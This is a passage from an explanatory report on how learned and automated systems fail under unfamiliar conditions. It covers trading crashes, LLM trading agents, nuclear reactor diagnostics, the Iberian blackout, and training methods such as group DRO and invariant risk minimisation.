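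The program treated high volume as a sign that there were enough buyers, which is usually reasonable. If the market trades 40,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 3,600. But if other firms start passing the same contracts back and forth, volume might double to 80,000, and the program would sell 7,200 even though no new buyer had arrived. Something like this happened at 2:45 p.m., when high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points at its worst, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney (2010).

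Many firms' trading systems then paused automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

The selling program was a fixed rule, and a person chose to use it that day. The crash shows that a rule can depend on a convenient proxy, in this case trading volume as a sign of available buyers, without any training. It does not show whether a learned program would have done better. A program trained only on quiet days might have learned the same link between volume and buyers, much as a diagnostic model can learn to rely on a scanner's mark.

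### Zillow's home purchases, 2021

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. On 2 November 2021, it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). It wrote off about $304 million on homes it had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast a further $240–265 million of losses. It had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The write-off averaged about $31,000 per home bought that quarter, roughly 8% of Zillow's average selling price.

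Zillow used the Zestimate, its learned model for valuing homes, as a "starting point" for offers, its spokesperson said in CNN Business' *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*. The company also had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, and it blamed its losses on prices changing faster than ever before.

Using such a model to buy homes changes what its errors cost. Suppose a home is worth $400,000, and the model's estimate is equally likely to be $20,000 too low, exactly right or $20,000 too high, so its average error is zero. If owners know what their homes are worth and refuse low offers, the company buys only at the right price or $20,000 above it, and overpays by $10,000 on average. Testing the model on all homes would not reveal this loss. Zillow did not say how much such selection contributed.

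It is not clear that unfamiliar conditions caused the failure. One consultant told RealTrends, a trade publication, that this was "a Zillow problem" rather than a problem with valuation models, and two rivals in the same business were still expanding quickly. Zillow also reported a shortage of renovation and resale capacity, so it held homes for longer while prices changed. The case is good evidence that a company can rely too heavily on a forecast, but weaker evidence about how well learned models generalise.

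### Language models as traders

Trials of large language models (LLMs) that read prices and news and choose what to buy give a more direct test. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed three periods on the US stock market: the 2020 crash and recovery, the 2022 decline and the 2026 rise. In 91 runs of six small and mid-size models, none earned a statistically significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what market movements and common investment styles explain. Those factors accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. When Wang compared each decision with choosing a random company in the same sector on the same day, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would give the 50th.

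Backtests can easily make such traders look better than they are. Wang asked one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to guess how shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. A backtest over a period the model remembers therefore does not test it on unfamiliar conditions. Results also depend on when the backtest makes news available. A simple rule that traded on company announcements earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.067% when each headline became available only once it had been published.

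The strongest models have not clearly done better. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models develop strategies for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested them on 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts. In live trading, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with high scores on a popular chatbot ranking did not necessarily trade better. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave each model $10,000 of simulated money from November 2025, found that models that could explain finance well often struggled to trade.

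Other trials report profits. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concluded that LLM traders could make money in live markets and often beat simply holding the assets, though no model was consistently best. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its result is weak evidence about the language models in the design. Its largest fall from a peak was also bigger than the fund's. Short trials cannot settle whether LLM traders are profitable. In Wang's experiments, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

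Traders can also harm a market by acting alike, even if each is reasonably skilled. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned in November 2024 that firms relying on similar models and data could make markets more correlated. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in April 2025.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied 3,505 accounts, all run by the same language model, that traded cryptocurrency tokens with users' real money for 21 days. On 1 March, 1,544 accounts bought the same token within one hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical. Only 16% of accounts finished with a profit, partly because each trade cost 2.3% in fees.

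The accounts had only 12 tokens to choose from, and the contest periodically eliminated the weakest, so some of the convergence was inevitable. All the accounts also ran on the same harness, the software around the model. In a second group of agents, Barton and colleagues found that displaying an asset in a short list of top performers made agents 1.75 times as likely to choose it as the next asset down. Shared software could therefore produce correlated trading even among different models.

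### Limits, halts and kill switches

The main safeguards in trading do not depend on understanding the new situation. Position limits cap how much a trader may hold, trading halts stop everyone from trading for a time, and a kill switch cancels one trader's orders and blocks new ones. All act on quantities software can measure directly, such as the size of a position or a price change. With $2 of positions per dollar of capital instead of $8, Khandani and Lo's rule would have lost 6.85% in three days instead of 27%, whatever had caused the fall.

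A five-second trading halt ended the worst of the flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software detected that pending orders could cause a cascade of price falls, and it paused E-mini trading. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). Buyers returned and prices soon began to recover. The software did not need to identify the mutual fund or its selling program. The exchange's pause stopped both buying and selling, whereas the firms' individual pauses had removed buyers while selling continued.

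A trading halt works when a price has moved for a temporary reason, but it cannot restore value that has gone. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the US regulators warned that a five-second halt might be too short after major news. A kill switch leaves existing positions exposed, and selling them quickly can make losses worse, as it did in August 2007.

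A trading limit is safer in the software that sends the orders than in a model's instructions, because the software check works even when the model ignores its instructions. Wang found that an instruction to keep 30% in cash when markets were uncertain reduced one model's share of money in stocks by 30 percentage points, in all six comparisons. Barton and colleagues told agents to calculate how far a price could move before the exchange forcibly closed their position, but agents that stated the figure took positions just as large as those that didn't, and suffered forced closures more often (5.8% against 1.2%). Wang's instruction set a target, while Barton's only required a calculation.

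### How far trading counts as safety-critical

Trading is not safety-critical in the National Academies' sense, and some of its failures, unlike fatal accidents, can be undone. For example, exchanges cancelled the worst trades of May 2010 within hours.

Investors also accept risk on purpose. Khandani and Lo compare a gamble that pays $75,000 or $25,000 with equal probability with one that pays $100,000 with 98% probability and loses $1 million otherwise. The second has a higher average payoff, $78,000 against $50,000, but they see no single right choice. In their view, the losses of August 2007 were just a cost of doing business if the managers, investors and lenders all understood the risk and were willing to bear it.

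But that condition often fails. Khandani and Lo note that hedge-fund losses may reach people's pensions, and many Zillow employees lost their jobs because of its forecasts. A large enough failure could also cut off credit to businesses and households that never chose to take part. Regulators therefore have good reason to plan for rare market-wide failures as safety engineers do, even if most individual trading systems don't need that standard.

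## Power plants: accidents for which there is almost no data

Robotaxis keep recording new scenes on the road, but a nuclear reactor runs in much the same way for years. A plant that logs 1,000 instruments once a second collects more than 30 billion readings a year, nearly all from normal operation. There is almost no data on serious accidents. Reactors worldwide have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima involved only five reactors, of three different types.

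Engineers can't collect the missing data through trials. Regulators have let companies test small numbers of driverless cars on the road, but Lohn notes that such trials are less useful for nuclear plants, where a single complete failure could do more damage over a wider area. A system meant to recognise reactor accidents therefore has to learn from a simulator, a program that calculates how temperatures, pressures and flows would change after a pipe broke or a pump stopped. The system can learn only the accidents that someone has thought to simulate, and only as accurately as the simulator models them.

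### Control, advice and protection

A learned component could be used in any of three layers of a plant. Control systems keep the plant steady by adjusting valves, pumps and control rods. Diagnostic software helps the operators identify what has gone wrong. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, regardless of the operators' judgement or the diagnostic software's output.

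Protection systems get their reliability from redundancy. Many reactors have four protection channels and shut down if any two signal a dangerous condition. If each channel misses a dangerous condition 1 time in 1,000 and the channels fail independently, at least three will miss it, and the shutdown will fail, about 4 times in a billion. Four copies of the same trained model would tend to miss the same conditions, which could raise the failure rate towards 1 in 1,000. This is a strong reason to keep fixed limits in the protection layer.

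Researchers have mostly proposed using learned components to advise operators, so an error does harm only if operators act on it. Acting on wrong advice can still be dangerous, because operators can switch off protective equipment.

### The design basis and what lies beyond it

The design basis is the set of accidents and natural events that a plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public. It typically includes a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. Designers also assume that one safety component fails, and show by calculation that the reactor would still stay cool enough.

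A reactor's design basis resembles a driverless car's operational design domain, but a reactor has no equivalent of pulling over when conditions fall outside it. The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was much higher than the one the plant's owner had planned for. According to the National Academies, a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) holds only while the system operates in conditions similar to those its designers considered.

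Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for the rest, including combinations of failures. Suppose a pump fault makes a relief valve open once every two years, the valve sticks open 1 time in 50, and operators fail to notice and isolate it 1 time in 100. This sequence would damage the reactor about once in 10,000 years (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 per year). Now suppose the control panel misleads the operators about the valve, so they fail to isolate it half the time. The same sequence would then damage the reactor about once in 200 years.

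The method suits reactors because it needs no records of complete accidents. But the answer depends heavily on how well the analysts understand the links between failures, and the total leaves out any sequence that nobody thought of.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, trained operators faced a plant state that their training had not covered, and there are records of how they interpreted it. The accident is useful here for that reason, though it involved no learned system.

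At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water warmed and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that regulates the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. All of this was normal. Five seconds later the valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and the accident then developed as follows:

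1. A light on the control panel showed that the valve's opening mechanism had lost power. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.
2. As the pressure fell, two emergency pumps automatically began pouring about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system.
3. The operators could not see how much water covered the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because in normal operation it was always full. The operators judged by the level in the pressurizer instead.
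4. That level was rising, first because of the water from the pumps and then because water in the reactor began to boil and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer.
5. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose their normal control of the pressure. A few minutes into the accident, they stopped one emergency pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The core later overheated and partly melted.

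The pressurizer level worked like a shortcut in a learned model. In every state the operators had known, a high level meant that the reactor had plenty of water. Once the water in the reactor began to boil, the level could rise while the core was being uncovered.

The crew had evidence against their interpretation. The pressure was falling while the level rose, and the superintendent of technical support said afterwards that he had never seen this before. The pipe downstream of the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But small leaks had often kept that pipe close to 200°F, so the crew were used to ignoring its temperature.

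The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant's training programme met the NRC's standard and that its operator candidates had scored above the national average in licensing examinations. However, the training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, and the lessons did not cover accidents with several failures. The examinations measured performance on familiar situations, much like a test set drawn from the training data.

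The event would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The automatic response was right even though nobody had identified the fault, but the operators overrode it because they trusted a wrong diagnosis. Better advice might have stopped them, and so might a rule against reducing emergency cooling while the cause of falling pressure was unknown.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

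On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds, and about 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. According to their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the first blackout of its kind, caused by excessive voltage. The panel did not identify a learned system among the causes.

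Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid's electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

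Half an hour before the collapse, power flows on the grid began to oscillate. At 12:03, the controls of one renewable plant caused an oscillation that lasted five minutes. At 12:19, generators in Iberia began to swing against those in eastern Europe for about three minutes, a well-known type of oscillation. French and Spanish operators followed their agreed protocol, which damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains this for a general audience.

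| Action against the oscillations | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|
| Reconnect ten transmission lines | Higher, because each line carries less current |
| Reduce exports to France | Higher, because less power crosses Spain |
| Disconnect some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) | Higher, as the operators intended |
| Set the direct-current link to France to constant power | No direct effect |

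Reconnecting lines has a large effect because the reactive power a line absorbs depends on the square of its current. If one line carries current I and absorbs XI², two identical lines sharing that current absorb X(I/2)² each, or half as much in total. The second line also produces reactive power.

At 12:32 the voltage was within limits and the oscillations had stopped. Large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If they absorbed 1 Mvar of reactive power for every 5 MW they generated, for example, the cut would have removed 100 Mvar of absorption just as the voltage was rising. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Within 21 seconds, the grid lost another 727 MW and then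 928 MW. Each loss removed more absorption and reduced the load on more lines, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect.

The grid's last line of defence then activated as designed. When generation falls short and the grid's frequency drops, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to restore the balance. In this case, that also disconnected equipment that was absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further. Bialek adds that blocking this response would not have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that its defence systems had acted as planned but could not isolate such an incident. The automatic response at Three Mile Island suited an emergency that nobody had diagnosed, but the one in Spain made the problem worse, because whether a fallback is safe depends on the kind of emergency it was designed for.

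Experts disagree about how foreseeable the event was. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) argues that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Red Eléctrica had already noticed that renewable plants did not help to control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel also found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe.

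UKERC has the stronger argument about prevention. The exact sequence was new, but its elements were known, and the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have stopped the cascade. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand. More automatic capacity would have protected the grid against many sequences, including ones that nobody had listed.

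A learned controller might not have done better than the protocol. Records of past oscillations would have contained examples of the standard actions working, but none of a collapse from high voltage. A controller trained to copy the operators, or rewarded only for damping oscillations, would probably have taken the same steps.

### Networks that can answer "don't know"

Researchers have trained neural networks to diagnose reactor faults since at least the early 1990s. In *Nuclear Power Plant Status Diagnostics Using an Artificial Neural Network*, Bartlett and Uhrig (1992) trained one to classify selected accidents. A network of this type can only assign labels from a fixed list, so it misidentifies any accident not on the list as one that is. Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1994) described this problem in the subtitle of *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ*, "some networks don't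 know that they don't know".

Suppose a network diagnoses accidents from pressurizer level and pressure, each scaled so that +1 is a typical rise and −1 a typical fall. Its simulated training data contain two kinds of accident. In a loss of feedwater both signals rise, and in a pipe leak both fall. Because the signals always rise or fall together, training is underspecified and can weight them in different ways. One training run might produce the score z = 3 × level + pressure, and another z = level + 3 × pressure. Both networks convert z to a probability of feedwater loss with the same formula as the lung-scan model, and both diagnose the training accidents correctly with 98% confidence.

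If the level rises while the pressure falls, as at Three Mile Island, the network that relies more on level predicts a feedwater loss with 88% confidence, while the network that relies more on pressure predicts a leak with the same confidence.

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) argued that a classifier for a safety-critical plant should output "don't know" for any transient (a temporary departure from steady operation) outside its training data. This requires a measure of how close new data are to the training data, which the most popular type of network, the multilayer perceptron, lacks. A probabilistic neural network has one because it stores its training examples and scores each class by how near its examples are to the new input.

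In a simple version, a stored example at distance d contributes a score of e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ is a width that the designers choose. The state with rising level and falling pressure is at distance 2 from both training accidents. With σ = 0.5, its score for each is e^(−8), or 0.03% of the score for an exact match. If the designers require at least 1%, the network outputs "don't know". The threshold has to apply to the absolute score, because a network that only compared the classes with each other would give each accident a probability of 50%.

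The width σ is difficult to choose. With σ = 1, the same state scores 14% and passes the 1% threshold. With σ = 0.2, a slightly unusual pipe leak at distance 0.7 scores only 0.2%, so the network rejects an accident that it should recognise. Operators would soon learn to ignore a system that rejected too many ordinary faults, as the crew in Pennsylvania had learned to ignore the hot pipe.

Bartal and colleagues demonstrated their classifier on simulator data for the first reactor at San Onofre in California. Combining its successive answers as a transient developed made the diagnosis more accurate and consistent. They suggested using the nearest stored example to explain a diagnosis to the operator, who could then judge whether the resemblance was real.

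Others looked for different ways to reject a bad diagnosis. *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation* describes a network that comes with an estimate of its error, to help the operator judge whether to trust it. Embrechts and Benedek (2004), in *Hybrid identification of nuclear power plant transients with artificial neural networks*, found that standard networks had particular difficulty with "don't know" transients and reported a hybrid design that classified them correctly.

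These results are encouraging but come from simulated accidents. If a network answers "don't know" to all ten kinds of accident withheld from its training, researchers can be 95% confident only that it would fail to do so for fewer than about 26% of such accidents. That bound also assumes that future accidents resemble random draws from the same simulator, but the operators at Three Mile Island faced an accident that their simulator could not produce.

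### The gap between simulator and plant

A simulator can lack a state, as the one that trained those operators did, or it can include the right kinds of event with the wrong details. Before the blackout, a simulation based on the Spanish grid's rules would have kept power plants connected until the voltage passed the legal limit of 435 kV. Bialek points out that plants were disconnecting while the transmission voltage was still below that limit. The investigators found that many plants' protection settings did not match the requirements, and they could not establish why most of the 928 MW had disconnected. Many small rooftop solar systems also switched off, and grid operators mostly could not observe them.

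Small inaccuracies in a simulator can add up across signals. Suppose a network like the one above uses 50 signals instead of two, and each real reading differs from the simulated one by 0.3. With σ = 0.5, the score is e^(−9), or about 0.01%, even though the accident is in the training data. The network would output "don't know" because it had learned the simulator's version of the accident. Designers can use a larger σ to allow for the mismatch, but the network then also treats more new accidents as familiar. Moving a network to another plant causes the same problem, since pipes, pumps and instruments differ between plants.

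In a severe accident, water boils where it normally doesn't and equipment works outside its usual range, so engineers have little data to check a simulation against, as with simulated tornadoes for robotaxis. After an accident they can correct the simulator, and the Iberian panel was able to test its explanations in simulation. Both help with the next similar event.

### Regulators and trials

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published non-binding joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators start from established nuclear engineering practice and ask developers to consider both the consequences of an AI component's failure and how much autonomy it has. In 2023 the US regulator, the NRC, had already set out a scale of autonomy, from software that offers insights to a person up to machines that act on their own.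 Neither document sets a numerical requirement for performance on accidents outside the training data, so an applicant would still have to persuade the regulator case by case. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running the electricity supply, including grids.

Companies have started by using AI for tasks other than controlling the reactor. In late 2024 the owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, announced that staff would use generative AI to search the plant's technical documents. A wrong answer can still mislead staff, but they have time to check it against the original document.

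Fusion researchers have gone further in giving learned systems direct control, because a failed experiment usually just ends the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a controller trained entirely in a simulator had shaped the plasma in a real fusion device by adjusting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils. To narrow the gap between the simulator and the real device, they varied physical quantities they were unsure of and discouraged the controller from entering states the simulator modelled poorly. A fission plant cannot always avoid such states, since a stuck valve or an earthquake may force it into one.

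The French grid operator RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs keep a simulated grid working by switching connections and adjusting generators. In a 2020 version, an opponent cut lines without warning, which usefully tested how the programs handled unexpected faults. The standard simulation advances in five-minute steps and calculates a steady state at each one, which suits the problem of overloaded lines. The Iberian grid went from normal voltage to total collapse in less than a third of one step, so a controller trained this way would never have encountered a cascade like it, however long it trained.

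## Training systems to hold up when conditions change

The obvious way to prepare a system for unfamiliar conditions is to train it on more kinds of situation. Researchers have also changed the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that models rely less on patterns that may not hold when conditions change. Each method needs particular kinds of data and depends on something staying the same in the new conditions.

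The lung-scan example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the developers now have equal numbers of scans from two hospitals, A and B. The shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis in 75% of scans at every hospital. The scanner's mark, which is the shortcut, matches it in 95% of scans at A and 85% at B. The developers want to use the model at hospital C, where the mark matches the diagnosis in only 5% of scans.

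### Broader data and altered data

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, pools all the scans and minimises the average error. The mark is right for 90% of the pooled patients, so it gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, twice the shadow's 1.10. The model therefore relies on the mark and is 90% accurate in training but 5% accurate at C. Including the second hospital did not help because the shortcut worked there too. Broader data helps when it includes enough cases in which the shortcut fails. If the developers added scans from a hospital like C until they made up a third of the pool, the mark would be right for only 62% of patients, its weight would drop to about 0.48, and the model would rely on the shadow instead.

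Developers can also create such cases by augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples while keeping the answers the same. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as "feature removal". If the developers stamped a random mark on each copy of a scan, the mark would match the diagnosis half the time and its weight would fall to zero. The model would then be 75% accurate at all three hospitals. Developers used randomised simulation, which applies the same idea to a simulated world, to train the fusion controller and the drones that flew many computer-generated tracks.

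Both techniques require developers to know what may change and to be sure that the change doesn't affect the right answer. Randomising the shadow by mistake would leave the model with only the shortcut. The benefit is also specific to the changes included. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared two models, one trained on 14 million images with augmentation that altered brightness and contrast, and the other trained on 2 billion images. The model trained on fewer images was more accurate on distorted photographs (66.5% against 63.0%) but much less accurate on sketches (43.2% against 55.4%).

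### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error on whichever group of examples the model handles worst:

minimise over f: max over g of E_g[L(f(x), y)]

Here E_g is the average over group g. Developers must record the group of every training example, but not of new inputs. The method protects against any change in how common the groups are, as long as nothing changes within each group.

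If the developers treat each hospital as a group, the method makes no difference, because the mark still has the lower worst-case error. Following the mark gives an error rate of 5% at A and 15% at B, while following the shadow gives 25% at both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proved a more general result in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Under fairly mild conditions, minimising the worst error across training environments is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the errors, so it can lead to the same shortcut as ordinary training.

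The result changes if the developers group patients by whether the mark agrees with the diagnosis. A model that follows the mark is then wrong about everyone in one group. A model that follows the shadow has an error rate of 25% in both groups, so group DRO selects it. But the developers can only define these groups if they already know that the mark is a shortcut.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO raised the worst-group figure to 76.9%, but it made no difference on a set of celebrity faces.

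A large network can fit every training example, which brings the training error close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO almost nothing to minimise. When training was stopped early, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst-performing group of birds, against 6.7% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was 93.2%, about four points lower than that of ordinary training run to the end.

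Small groups remain a problem even then, because a model generalises less well from few examples. In one group DRO model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's error, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that developers choose. The adjustment for a group of 56 examples is ten times as large as for a group of 5,600.

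### Looking for relationships that stay the same

The data from A and B contain a clue that the mark is unreliable. Its best weight is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 at A and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 at B, while the shadow's best weight is 1.10 at both. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses this kind of clue. It looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every training environment.

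That condition is hard to enforce directly, so they proposed a practical version that adds a penalty to the error:

minimise over f: Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ·(slope_e)²]

R_e is the average error in environment e, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The slope is the rate at which the error changes when all the model's scores are multiplied by a number slightly above 1. The pooled model is too cautious at A, where larger scores would reduce the error and the slope is about −0.08. It is too confident at B, where smaller scores would reduce the error and the slope is about +0.08. It therefore incurs a penalty at both hospitals. A model that uses only the shadow, with a weight of 1.10, has a slope of zero at both, so it beats the pooled model once λ is large enough.

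Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) by training a network to tell images of the digits 0–4 from images of 5–9. They reversed a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. With IRM, the scores were 70.8% and 66.9%. The IRM test score was not far below the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey images.

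IRM depends on the shortcut's reliability varying between training environments. If the mark were 95% reliable at both A and B, its best weight would be the same at both, and IRM would keep it. The available theory requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation, although two were often enough in experiments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a comparable guarantee for non-linear models. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can fail on variants of the coloured-digit test, most clearly when colour is the stable cue and shape is the shortcut.

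Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that invariance is least necessary when people label images by looking at them, because the link between image and label is then usually stable and ordinary training has a good chance of working. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy that follows an X-ray.

### Adapting in the new conditions

Developers can also adjust a model after it reaches hospital C. Tamang and colleagues classify methods by the data they need from the new conditions. Transfer learning uses labelled examples, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none.

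Unlabelled scans from C would show that something had changed, because the shadow and the mark agree for about 70% of patients at A and B but for only 27.5% at C. The scans would not show which cue had failed, because the agreement rate would be the same if the mark were still 95% reliable and the shadow had dropped to 25%. A method that adapts by making the model more confident in its own answers would strengthen its reliance on the mark.

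Ten diagnoses from C would almost certainly settle the question, since the mark would be right for none or one of the ten patients. The best rule at C is to read the mark backwards. This is 95% accurate there, which is better than using the shadow, but it would fail badly at the next hospital.

| Method | What the developers need to know | Accuracy at A and B | Accuracy at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing extra | 90% | 5% |
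| Group DRO, grouped by hospital | Source of each scan | 90% | 5% |
| Group DRO, grouped by whether the mark agrees | Which cue is the shortcut | 75% | 75% |
| Augmentation with random marks | Which cue is the shortcut | 75% | 75% |
| IRM | Source of each scan | 75% | 75% |
| Adaptation to C | Some diagnoses from C | 10% | 95% |

Adaptation, like any learning on the spot, depends on feedback. It also makes approval harder, because Koopman's warning about software updates applies continuously to a model that keeps updating itself.

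### Large comparisons of the methods

Worked examples favour specialised methods because whoever writes the example knows which cue will fail. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to measure how much the methods help without that knowledge. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. They gave nine methods the same networks and augmentation, tried 20 combinations of settings for each, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

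Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains, compared with 67.2% for the best specialised method, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results, which suggests that much of the apparent progress came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

How researchers chose settings explains part of IRM's poor results. When they chose by accuracy on familiar domains, IRM scored 51.8% on coloured digits and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they chose by accuracy on the hidden domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Choosing settings by accuracy on familiar domains favours the shortcut, much as ordinary training does. Developers who have labelled data from the new domain can avoid this problem, but they could also train on those data.

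Cartoons and coloured digits are artificial tests, so *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten data sets with shifts from real applications. With standard training, accuracy at spotting tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% at familiar hospitals and 70.3% at a new one. At the new hospital, CORAL, a method that makes a network's internal features statistically similar across domains, scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and group DRO 68.4%. Scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the three clearly helped. The only data set of the ten on which one of these methods clearly helped was for detecting toxic online comments, where group DRO raised accuracy on the worst demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Group DRO was designed for tasks like this one, where every group is present and labelled in training.

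Koh and colleagues chose data sets for their large drops in performance, so WILDS does not show how common such drops are. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location for software that recognises objects on the road.

A recent comparison gives a slightly better picture of specialised methods. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They call the gains over ordinary training marginal, but the gains varied by task:

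| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of spoken opinions | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Actions in kitchen videos (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Faults in electric motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

The method that did best on kitchen videos came last on motors, so a developer could not have safely chosen it for motors based on its results on other tasks. On motors, the task closest to safety-critical work, even the best method left most of the performance gap. Training on data from the new operating conditions closed almost all of it. A factory can often run a motor under a new load and record the result, and that may help more than any change to the training objective.

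### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

Since ordinary training held up so well, researchers asked whether improving accuracy on familiar data also improves it on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large networks, on pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets. In many pairs, accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar set but almost perfectly predictable from accuracy on the familiar one. The fit had an R² (where 1 is perfect) of 0.996 for a re-collected version of ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

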